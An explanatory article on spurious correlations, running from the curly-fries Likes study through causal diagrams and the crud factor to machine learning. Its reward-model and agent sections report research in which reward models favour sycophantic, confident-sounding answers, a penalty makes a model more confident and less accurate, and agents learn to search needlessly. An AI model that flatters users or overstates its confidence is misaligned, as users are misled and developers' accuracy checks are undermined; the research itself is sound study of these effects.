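# Spurious predictive correlations in learned models, and how to tell them from causal signals

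## The curly-fries finding and what "spurious" means

A spurious correlation is an association between two things that does not come from one of them causing the other. Computer models that learn from records of behaviour, such as purchases, searches or clicks, pick up many spurious correlations, because fitting keeps any association that improves prediction, regardless of why. In a much-repeated example, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) showed in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* that a model could estimate personal attributes of Facebook users from the pages they had liked. They listed a page called "Curly Fries" among the best predictors of high intelligence, although curly fries have no evident bearing on intelligence. The study left open whether the link was a fluke of one data set, a usable clue, or a sign of some real cause.

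### The 2013 study

Facebook's Like button lets users mark approval of almost anything with its own page, such as a band, brand, book or slogan. In 2013, these Likes were public by default. The researchers obtained their Likes data through myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell had created. According to *Predicting Psychology from Social Data* (Stillwell, 2018), the app launched in 2007 and offered real psychometric tests with free feedback, and six million people submitted their data through it.

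The 2013 study used a small part of that pool. Its users had liked more than nine million things, most of them liked by only one or a few users, so the researchers dropped every Like with fewer than 20 users and every user with fewer than two Likes. That left 58,466 volunteers from the United States and 55,814 Likes, with roughly ten million user–Like pairs.

Only 1,350 of these people, a little over 2% of the sample, had intelligence scores, while 54,373 had personality scores. The researchers measured intelligence with Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal multiple-choice test of reasoning, which they had shortened to 20 questions. They used the scores to compare these users with one another, not with the general population. The test score is the *trait*, the attribute the model predicts. Each Like is an *indicator* (machine-learning researchers say "feature"), a recorded item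 the model uses to predict the trait.

The model condensed each person's Likes into 100 summary numbers and estimated the trait from those. The researchers split the users at random into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with a model fitted on the other nine. This is a *held-out test*, which measures accuracy on data not used to build the model. For intelligence, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

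The model's correlation of 0.39 for intelligence seems moderate. It predicted age much better, at 0.75, and satisfaction with life much worse, at 0.17. Squaring 0.39 gives about 0.15, so the predictions account for roughly 15% of the variation in intelligence scores. The correlation is also about half of that between people's scores when they take the test twice. Later work on personality found values of similar size. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 when researchers predicted the five main personality traits from social-media traces.

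### One page among 55,814

The 0.39 belongs to the whole model. The famous claim concerns a single indicator, and it needs evidence of its own.

Kosinski and colleagues listed the Likes "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report" (a satirical television show), "Science" and "Curly Fries" among the best predictors of high intelligence. Those for low intelligence included "Sephora" (a chain of cosmetics shops), "I Love Being A Mom", "Harley Davidson" and "Lady Antebellum" (a country band). They noted that some Likes clearly relate to the attribute they predict, while "there is no obvious connection between Curly Fries and high intelligence". They did not propose a hidden connection, but Kosinski told Science News that he was eager to explore the link.

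A model that adds up thousands of weak indicators can predict moderately well even if some of them contribute nothing. Removing Curly Fries from the data would almost certainly leave the 0.39 correlation unchanged. The held-out test is therefore good evidence that Likes taken together carry information about test scores, but very little evidence that this particular Like does.

The researchers used a simpler method for single Likes. According to the study's supplement, they averaged the trait scores of the people who had liked each page, then picked out pages with the most extreme averages from among Likes with more than 100 users. The resulting table has ten entries for high intelligence, listed as "selected" in its heading, including Mozart, *The Godfather* and "Morgan Freemans Voice". The researchers published no average score for the curly-fries fans, no margin of error and, most importantly,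 no count of how many of the 1,350 test-takers had liked the page.

The 100-user threshold probably does not ensure that a page's average score is reliable. If it counts fans in the full sample of 58,466, a page that just passed it would have, on average, two or three fans among the test-takers, which is too few for a meaningful average. The threshold could instead count only fans with a known score on the trait in question. But then more than 7% of the test-takers would need to have liked a page for it to qualify, and the average page in the data had only about 180 fans, or 0.3% of all users. The same threshold also applies to a trait that the researchers knew for only 766 people, and the pages listed there include "Deliberately Driving Slower When Being Tailgated". It is hard to believe that more than one in eight of those people had liked that page, so the first reading seems more likely.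 Curly Fries may still have been far more popular than the minimum, and with a few dozen fans among the test-takers its average would be meaningful.

Another analysis came close to testing single Likes. For 500 users who each had at least 300 Likes, the researchers made predictions from one randomly chosen Like, then two, and so on up to 300. Even one Like gave what they called nonnegligible accuracy. But they plotted results for gender, age and the personality trait Openness, and a random Like is different from one picked out of thousands for its extreme average.

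The researchers published no figure for the strength of the link, so people who retold the finding described it differently. The University of Cambridge's announcement called it a "strong but seemingly incongruous or random link". Science News wrote that curly fries and thunderstorms were each weakly linked to higher intelligence. Macmillan's *Will Eating Curly Fries Make You Intelligent?*, a psychology textbook passage, describes a "strong positive correlation" and rightly warns students against concluding that the fries have any effect. In HuffPost's contributor profile *David Stillwell*, Stillwell says that people who like the curly fries page have a higher IQ. That may well be true of the people in the sample, but judging whether it is true of anyone else requires numbers that the researchers did not publish.

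### Correlation, prediction and intervention

"Strong" and "weak" can both describe the same data, and a small invented example shows how. Two events correlate positively when they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 like the page and 200 are high scorers. If liking the page were unrelated to scoring high, about 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 people would be in both groups. If the real count is 30, then 30% of the fans are high scorers, compared with 19% of everyone else. Despite this seemingly large gap, the correlation coefficient is only 0.08, because so few people like the page that knowing who does explains little of the difference between people in general. A ranking by average score, like the one in the 2013 supplement, reflects the gap, so it can put a page at the top that would add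 almost nothing to a prediction for most users.

*Prediction* can use the surplus whatever produced it, as long as the next thousand people resemble the first thousand. Learning that a stranger from the same population likes the page should raise the estimated probability that they are a high scorer from 20% to 30%.

*Intervention* means setting a variable from outside to see what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as setting a variable's value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. A randomised trial aims to do this by having a coin flip, rather than education or health insurance, decide who takes the drug. For curly fries, an experimenter would flip a coin for each of 1,000 people to decide who likes the page, then test everyone. A common notation distinguishes choosing to like the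 page from being made to like it. P(high score | like) is the share of high scorers among people who chose to like the page, 30% in the example. P(high score | do(like)) is the share among people whom an experimenter made like it, which is 20% if the click has no effect on anyone's reasoning.

Data on who likes what, however much we collect, can't by itself turn the first quantity into the second. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares the field's main formal frameworks, states that claims about interventions in general need assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, adds that these assumptions have to come from knowledge of the subject matter.

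*Causal diagrams* are a way to write such assumptions down. Each variable gets a name, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. Intervening on a variable amounts to erasing the arrows that point into it, since its usual causes no longer decide its value. Rohrer shows that every path through such a diagram, however long, breaks down into three shapes:

- A → B → C, a chain. A and C can correlate, because A affects C by way of B.
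- A ← B → C, a fork. A and C can correlate although neither affects the other, because B affects both.
- A → B ← C, an inverted fork. A and C do not correlate on account of B, unless somebody sorts or selects the cases by B.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had a good example of the fork, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works out with numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurants. On 10% of nights the food is bad. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so either one is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3% of nights (0.17 × 0.17). The actual figure is 7.3%:

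0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073

A stage manager who hears that the leading lady is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading man is ill too from 17% to 43%. But keeping the leading lady away from the restaurant would not change the leading man's risk. Once the manager knows that the food was bad, the probability that the leading man is ill is 80% whether or not the leading lady is ill. In Reichenbach's terms, the shared cause "screens off" its effects from each other, which makes it possible to check for a shared cause that somebody has measured.

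### Where the association could come from

Reichenbach held that when two events are really correlated, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both. Philosophers dispute whether this is always true, with quantum physics as the hardest case, but it is a sensible starting point for Likes and test scores. That gives three possible explanations, and working from a sample adds two more, because a sample can show a correlation that the population lacks, and the way people get into a sample can create one. The stories below are invented, and no evidence supports any of them.

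| Source of the association | Diagram | A curly-fries story |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | no arrows | A handful of high scorers among the test-takers happened to like the page, and another sample would show nothing. |
| The indicator causes the trait | Like → score | The page posts visual puzzles, and its fans get better at them. |
| The trait causes the indicator | score → Like | People who reason well find it funnier to declare a public fondness for a potato. |
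| A shared cause | Like ← student life → score | Colleges admit people who test well, and college canteens serve curly fries. |
| Selection into the data | Like → takes the test ← score | Fans of snack pages mostly skip reasoning tests, and only the cleverest of them bother. |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In raw data, one variable often has a small effect on the other, and a shared cause produces the rest of the correlation. Some proposals also fit more than one row. In *Your social media "likes" expose more than you think*, the computer scientist Golbeck (2013) suggested that the page caught on among clever people and then spread between friends, which combines an accident at the start with a shared social circle afterwards.

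Selection is the least intuitive row in the table. Rohrer imagines a burdensome questionnaire that people finish only if they are persistent or intelligent. Among those who finish, persistence and intelligence will tend to correlate *negatively* even if they are unrelated in the population, because finishers who lack one usually have the other. The curly-fries correlation is positive, so this kind of selection would not explain it. The simplest way for selection to produce a positive correlation is for one factor to make people more likely to enter the data and the other to make them less likely. In the table's example, high ability makes a person more likely to take the test, and liking snack pages makes them less likely. This is possible, but it assumes something more specific than that the volunteers were unusual.

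The rows where one variable causes the other also need some care, because they support different actions. Consider the "Science" page, which sits beside Curly Fries on the 2013 list and which nobody finds puzzling. Suppose the natural explanation is right, so that people who reason well tend to enjoy science, and people who enjoy science like the page:

intelligence → interest in science → Like

The Like is then an effect of the trait, but changing the Like would not change the trait. Paying a thousand people to like "Science" would remove the arrow from intelligence to the Like, and their scores would stay the same because no arrow leads from the Like back to intelligence. The paid Likes would also tell us nothing about the people who clicked. The natural explanation could be wrong, too. Schooling might raise test scores and interest in science separately, which would make this a fork. An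 indicator that is easy to explain can also be weak, and Science News described the correlation for liking science as weak too.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

People who call the curly-fries link spurious can mean that it is due to chance, that it is not causal, or that it is unstable and fails when the setting changes. The last meaning is common in machine learning.

The second is the standard meaning in statistics, and it includes the first. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe the conventional definition as a non-causal relationship that arises from coincidence or a third variable. Some machine-learning work uses this definition. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, applies the word to associations that reflect no real causal relationship, and uses causal diagrams to specify which associations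 those are.

Most of the field uses the word more loosely. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and recorded what each treated as the fault in a spurious correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. For the largest group, 126 papers (44%), the fault was that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data. For 104 it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, for 80 that it is harmful, and for 53 that a human would not use it. A paper could count under more than one heading. Some papers also mix senses. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, begins with correlations that are coincidental or confounded by an outside variable, but its formal definition requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, and a confounded attribute can predict the label very well. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers,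 defines spurious correlations as features that correlate with the target but have "no semantic meaning", and treats poor generalisation as the usual consequence.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and night-time brightness correlate. Bell and Wang use this as an example of a correlation that is spurious by the statistical definition, since changing the tide would not change the brightness, yet stable enough to predict with. They also describe a model that other researchers built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. The model had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token's position indicated the hospital and so, roughly, how common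 pneumonia was among its patients. It would be useless at a hospital where technicians placed the token differently. In both examples the predictor does not cause what it predicts, but only the correlation between tides and brightness is safe to rely on in a new place.

A correlation with a causal basis can also be unstable. If Facebook started recommending the "Science" page to every new user, many people with no special interest in science would like it. Clever people would still like the page because they enjoy science, but the Like would lose most of its value as an indicator of intelligence.

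Using "spurious" only in its causal sense lets us use separate words where a single one causes confusion. An *artefact* is an association that does not hold beyond the sample where it was found. A *proxy* is an indicator that predicts a trait in new data although neither causes the other, as the brightness of the night predicts the tides. Artefacts and proxies are both spurious correlations, but only proxies are useful for prediction. A *causal signal* is an indicator that correlates with a trait because one causes the other, in either direction. "Science" would be a causal signal if the natural explanation is right.

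Whether a correlation is an artefact or a proxy depends on where the new data come from. If the curly-fries link came entirely from who chose to take the test, it would appear again in the next batch of myPersonality volunteers, and the app's owner could use it for prediction. But a researcher who tested a random sample of Americans would not find it.

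## How a model comes to rely on an odd indicator

A fitted model's weights don't show whether the associations behind them are artefacts, proxies or causal signals. The weights are calculated from a table of who liked which pages. Working through the 2013 method by hand shows that a page can get a large weight even if nobody who took the test liked it.

### From Likes to weights

Kosinski and colleagues arranged their data as a matrix, M, with one row per user and one column per Like. An entry is 1 if the user liked the page and 0 if not. The matrix below is an invented example with five users and four pages. Three of the users also have an intelligence score, given as a distance from the average.

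| User | Science | Curly Fries | Sephora | Harley Davidson | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

*Singular-value decomposition* breaks a matrix like this into patterns called components. Each component assigns a number to every page, and the components come in order of how much of the matrix they account for. This matrix has three:

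| Component | Science | Curly Fries | Sephora | Harley Davidson | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |

The researchers kept the largest components, 100 of them in the case of intelligence, and dropped the rest. Here we keep two. If V is the matrix that has these two components as its columns, the users' scores on them are

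C = MV

A user's score on a component is the sum of the component's numbers for the pages the user liked. Dan and Eve each score 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 on the first component and 0 on the second. Ana and Cleo each score 0 on the first and 0.71 on the second, and Ben scores 0 and 1.41.

The last step is a linear regression, which chooses the coefficients that make the average squared error as small as possible:

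predicted test score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂

We set α to 0 to simplify the arithmetic, since the test scores are already distances from the average. Ana is the only test-taker with a score on the second component, so β₂ × 0.71 must equal her test score of 1, which gives β₂ = 1.41. Dan and Eve have identical Likes, so the model's best prediction for both is their mean test score, −1, which gives β₁ = −0.71.

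The model's two coefficients imply a weight for each page. Because C = MV, the predictions Cβ equal M(Vβ), so the page weights are the entries of Vβ. The weight is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 for Science, also 1 for Curly Fries, and −0.5 each for Sephora and Harley Davidson.

Curly Fries gets the same weight as Science, so the model predicts a score of +1 for Cleo, whose only Like is Curly Fries. The weight comes through Ben, who never took the test but likes both pages and is the only connection between them in the data. We dropped the third component, which held the difference between the pages, so the regression could not give them different weights. If Cleo took the test and scored −1, β₂ would fall to 0, and Science would lose its weight along with Curly Fries.

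In the real study, the decomposition used every user, but the regression for intelligence could use only the 1,350 test-takers. That was far too few people to estimate a separate weight for each page. It was enough to estimate 100 coefficients, but each page's weight then depended on the other pages its fans tended to like. A hundred components can separate pages far better than two, so Curly Fries and Science did not necessarily end up close together. How much the fitted model relied on Curly Fries is unknown, because the famous list ranked pages by their fans' average scores, not by Vβ.

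### Popular pages and diminishing returns

The most informative indicators are often of little use to a model because few people display them. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled as gay had links to explicitly gay groups such as "Being Gay". The predictions therefore relied on pages that were less informative but more popular, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives".

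A short formula gives the share of the variation in a trait that one page can explain by itself:

r² = p(1 − p)d²

Here p is the share of users who like the page, and d is the gap between fans and everyone else in their average on the trait, in standard deviations. If 0.5% of users like a page and its fans average 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else, the page explains 1.1% of the variation in the trait. A page that 20% of users like explains 1.4%, even if its fans average only 0.3 standard deviations above everyone else. In the 2013 data, 0.3% of users liked the average page, so its fans would have to average 1.8 standard deviations above everyone else in intelligence for the page to explain even 1% of the variation.

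A model can add up many weak indicators, but with diminishing returns, as the 2013 predictions from one to 300 Likes showed. To see why, suppose that a trait has variance 1 and that each indicator equals the trait plus its own independent noise, also of variance 1. The best prediction from k indicators then has an average squared error of

1/(k + 1)

The first indicator cuts the error from 1 to 0.50, the second to 0.33 and the third to 0.25, while the tenth reduces it by less than 0.01. Real Likes reduce the error less, because the information in them overlaps. Knowing that someone likes a fifth country band adds little to knowing that they like four. If half the noise in each indicator is common to all of them, the error never falls below 0.33, however many Likes the model uses.

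### Why training does not favour causes

Using every indicator that improves prediction carries a risk, as the case of two indicators shows. Regression gives each indicator a weight of 1/3, and the error is 0.33. With the first indicator alone, the weight would be 1/2 and the error 0.50, so adding the second improves the prediction.

Now suppose that the second indicator keeps its variance, which is 2, but loses its link to the trait. The model still has its old weights, so its error becomes

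(1 − 1/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 0.78

The first term arises because the model now captures only a third of the trait, the second comes from the noise in the first indicator, and the third comes from the second indicator, which is now pure noise. An error of 0.78 is still better than the error of 1 from always guessing the average, but much worse than the 0.50 of a model without the second indicator. Whether to include that indicator therefore depends on how likely the link is to last. In this example, including it reduces the error on average if the chance of the link breaking is below 37.5%.

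Regression can't take causes into account here even in principle. The weights depend only on the variances of the trait and the two indicators, and on how the three vary together. Suppose that the first indicator were a cause of the trait and accounted for half of its variance, while the second were still the trait plus noise:

first indicator → trait → second indicator

Every variance and covariance would be the same as before, so both weights would again be 1/3. But changing the first indicator would now change the trait, and changing the second would not.

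*Shortcut learning* is a model's reliance on an indicator that works in the training data but fails where the correlation doesn't hold. Researchers usually measure it by dividing the test cases into groups, such as water birds photographed on land, and comparing accuracy in the worst group with accuracy overall. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for neural networks trained in the ordinary way, to minimise average error.

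| Benchmark | What the model predicts | Misleading indicator | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird in a photo | land or water in the background | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | hair colour in a portrait | gender | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another | words such as "never" | 81.0% | 66.4% |

A gap like this can come from a lack of examples of rare cases rather than from a shortcut. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, average accuracy was 88.6% and worst-group accuracy was 41.7%, but some of the diseases are rare, especially in certain minority groups. The gap can also be small, as on a registry of heart patients, where it was less than two points.

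In the Waterbirds case, the network had evidently extracted the features it needed to recognise the birds, but the original training had put too much weight on the wrong features. When Gourabathina and colleagues corrected only the final layer, which turns the extracted features into a prediction, worst-group accuracy rose to 90.1%, and average accuracy rose too.

One reason may be that training favors large patterns, meaning those that account for much of the variation in the data. Many linear models carry a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from fitting noise. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, showed that once all patterns are on the same scale, the penalty for each is its squared weight divided by its variance. A large pattern therefore incurs little penalty, whether or not it is related to the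 task. Keeping only the top 100 components, as in 2013, favors large patterns more crudely. When Holstege and colleagues rescaled all patterns to equal variance before fitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 points. On MultiNLI the change made no clear difference, so the misleading pattern is not always a large one.

### Reward models: what predicts approval

Chatbot developers face the curly-fries problem when they train on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is predicting people's approval, and it can use any property of an answer as an indicator.

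In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven collections of such choices for indicators, without deciding in advance what to look for. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Their method has the same two stages as the 2013 one. First, they turned each pair of answers into numbers representing how the texts differ, and trained a small neural network to describe each difference with about four of 32 recurring features. A language model put each feature into words. Then they regressed people's choices on the features, holding answer length constant. On average, this simple model improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did.

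On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher than answers without them. Answers that refused the request had a win rate 31 points lower. Visitors often preferred an unsafe answer to a correct refusal, and a reward model trained on their votes learned the same preference. On a safety test where guessing would give 25%, the model was right only 8.9% of the time. When the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest examples, accuracy rose to 46.2%.

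The closest counterpart to Curly Fries comes from another of the collections, Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the people judging the answers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers where it matters.

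They also say they can't tell which features cause people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes them. Whether a feature is a causal signal also depends on what the developers want to predict. Bold headings may well cause visitors to vote for an answer, which would make them a causal signal of approval but at best a proxy for correctness. Some of these associations also depend on who is judging. Flippant jokes were associated with approval on Reddit and LMArena, but with disapproval in the HH-RLHF dataset.

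Replacing the human judges with a language model does not solve the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, a language model that judged answers by the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Labels of this kind record which answer the judge preferred but not why.

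*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested what five finished reward models rely on by giving them answers that differed in a chosen respect. One test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions where a model had ranked the correct answer first. The models then sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. All five also favoured confident wording. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

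The results for length are less uniform. The oldest of the five models was no better than chance at picking correct solutions to school mathematics problems when right and wrong solutions were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct one when padding had lengthened it from about 170 words to 480. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think the curation went too far.

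Correcting a model's reliance on one indicator can also shift that reliance to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a fixed reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or word fragment). Answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither figure moved in runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. This probably happened because hedging takes words and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so sounding sure became an easier way to score well once length was penalized. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues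 reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of shift.

An odd indicator also affected ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in its answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that was meant to recognise good answers but accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the signal and filtered out training data with creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

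### Agents that learn the wrong cue

An *agent* is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web or running code. It may learn a spurious cue for an action while its final answers stay correct, which can make the problem harder to notice than one that shows up in the answers. Training often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a pointless search.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted such a cue. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. In each training run, they added the same irrelevant text to all the factual questions. They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without that text and counted how often it searched the web.

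| Text added to the factual questions | Searches on advanced problems, without → with the text | Searches on school problems, without → with the text |
|---|---|---|
| a label imitating a web index | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| an instruction to put the final answer in tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| a tag reading "reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

For agents trained without any added text, the same comparison never showed an increase of more than two points. The largest effect, 39.2 points, came with little change in accuracy. The agent solved 83.0% of the school problems with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, so anyone who graded only the answers would have missed the effect. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy on school problems more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

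In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached text that looked like computer code to the mathematics problems, but the agent did not start running code on factual questions to any meaningful extent. They think the agent had not learned to use code well enough for the cue to trigger it, because its accuracy on mathematics stayed flat during training while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The meaning of the cue also seemed to matter, since code-like text attached to the factual questions added at most 3.5 points of needless searching. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it rests on one task the agent learned and one it did not, with a single training run per condition.

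Yang and colleagues also varied how strongly one cue, the instruction about tags, correlated with searching. When 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue still raised needless searches on advanced problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no such effect. In a linear regression, a weaker correlation would reduce the cue's weight gradually rather than suddenly eliminate it. If larger studies confirm the threshold, moderately correlated cues would be harmless to agents of this kind, but the evidence so far comes from one cue and one model.

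The remedy that worked was to penalize unnecessary tool use directly. A second language model classified each tool use as necessary or unnecessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. The cues then increased searching by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall overall.

### Guessing traits from text

Setting the 2013 model's weights required test scores. A large language model can guess a writer's age, home region or personality from a few paragraphs without that step, because its training text already connects ways of writing with kinds of people. It can use explicit statements, word choice, and associations as odd as the one with curly fries. There is no equivalent of Vβ to inspect afterwards, and the model's own explanation of a guess may not match what produced it.

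People's choices between answers also reveal something about them, though apparently less than one might expect. In the Community Alignment data, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. They estimated the strength of each person's preference from up to 16 of that person's conversations, but these estimates improved predictions of the same person's other choices by only about 1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy.

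If a language model was trained on large amounts of web text, its training data probably included many retellings of the 2013 finding that linked liking Curly Fries to intelligence. If the model rates a fan of curly fries as clever, it may only be reproducing those retellings, in which case its rating is no evidence that the finding is true.

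## Shared causes: why almost everything about people is correlated

In large datasets about people, almost any two variables correlate at least weakly, so it wouldn't be very surprising if a new study found that fans of Curly Fries really do score a little higher on reasoning tests. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these widespread correlations the *crud factor*, a name he took from his colleague David Lykken.

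### The crud factor

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, thought that males and females in Minnesota would never be exactly equal, on average, at naming colours. Any such skill depends on many causes in people's genes and life histories, and many of those causes correlate with one another. The two averages would match exactly only if all these influences balanced perfectly.

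In 1966 a University of Minnesota testing programme gave 57,000 high-school seniors a questionnaire about their families, plans, hobbies and clubs. The psychologists Meehl and Lykken compared 45 variables from it and found a statistically significant link in 92% of the 990 pairs. Some of the links are hard to explain. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist, and 36% of the pupils in one Lutheran synod belonged to a youth group outside school, compared with 21% in another.

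Scores on an aptitude test differed by number of siblings, birth order, sex, planned occupation and religion. A page whose fans differed from other pupils in any of these ways would probably have been linked to test scores too.

Chance can't explain correlations this widespread. *Everything Is Correlated*, an online anthology, includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables measured on 1,000 people, in which only 0.2% of pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1. The anthology also quotes a 1997 objection by Mulaik and colleagues that answers the same people give to the same test are bound to be related. But they described the Minnesota variables as items from a personality test, when many were facts and plans, such as the father's occupation or the choice of college. A shared questionnaire may have created some of the correlations, but probably not most.

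Meehl calculated how the crud factor affects tests of theories. Suppose a psychologist picks a theory and two variables at random, then pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. If the typical correlation in the field is 0.30, people in the top half on the first variable will average about half a standard deviation above the rest on the second. With 37 people in each group, a common size for such studies, the test detects a difference that large 64% of the time. The psychologist's guess about the direction is right half the time, so the meaningless prediction succeeds about 32% of the time, far more often than the 5% that researchers usually have in mind. A positive correlation between liking curly fries and being clever therefore lends little support to a story that "predicts" it.

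Meehl's value of 0.30 may be too high. He based it partly on correlations between scales from the same questionnaires, and other psychologists have suggested values closer to 0.10 for some fields. *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'* (2021) estimates a minimum from two large samples used in research on aggression.

Without an agreed value for crud, researchers can use the idea selectively. *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) reviews the idea's history and concludes that psychologists poorly understand it and find it "a convenient tool" for disregarding results they don't want. *Travel Grant Report by Amy Orben* describes going through about 200 works and finding that they defined the term in many different ways. The objection is fair, because a researcher who dismisses a rival's correlation of 0.05 as crud has to explain why their own correlation of 0.05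 is anything more. Orben and Lakens define crud as real correlations that come from causal structures, which makes dismissal harder. Calling the curly-fries link crud would therefore mean that it has causes nobody has identified, not that it is a fluke.

### What a larger sample adds

When both variables are yes-or-no, such as liking a page and scoring high, the usual test of significance multiplies the squared correlation by the number of people:

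χ² = N × r²

The link counts as significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84. The weakest correlation that passes is therefore √(3.84/N), which shrinks as the sample size N grows.

| People in the sample | Weakest significant correlation | Share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.8% |
| 1,350 (the test-takers in the 2013 study) | 0.053 | 0.28% |
| 57,000 | 0.008 | 0.007% |

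Companies that run large online experiments have the same problem. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) describes a check for imbalances between groups of users that reports Cramér's V alongside the significance test. V does not grow with sample size, and for two yes-or-no variables it equals the size of the correlation. The check flags an imbalance only if it is statistically significant and V is above 0.01.

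Another remedy is to compare a correlation with the field's usual background correlations instead of with zero. *The Crud Factor*, an explainer by Kording, gives a formula for this:

z = |atanh(r)| / √(σ² + 1/(n − 3))

Here atanh is a standard transformation that barely changes small correlations, σ is the spread of the background correlations, and 1/(n − 3) is the variance from sampling error. More data reduces the sampling error but not σ. If σ is 0.1, the background correlations contribute more variance than sampling error once the sample exceeds about 103 people.

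In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people, 30% of a page's fans were high scorers, compared with 19% of everyone else, which is a correlation of 0.083. If the two variables were unrelated, a correlation that strong would appear less than 1% of the time. But with a background spread of 0.1, about 43% of arbitrary pairs would look at least as strongly correlated. Finding the same correlation in 100,000 people would all but rule out chance, yet about 40% of arbitrary pairs would still look at least as strong.

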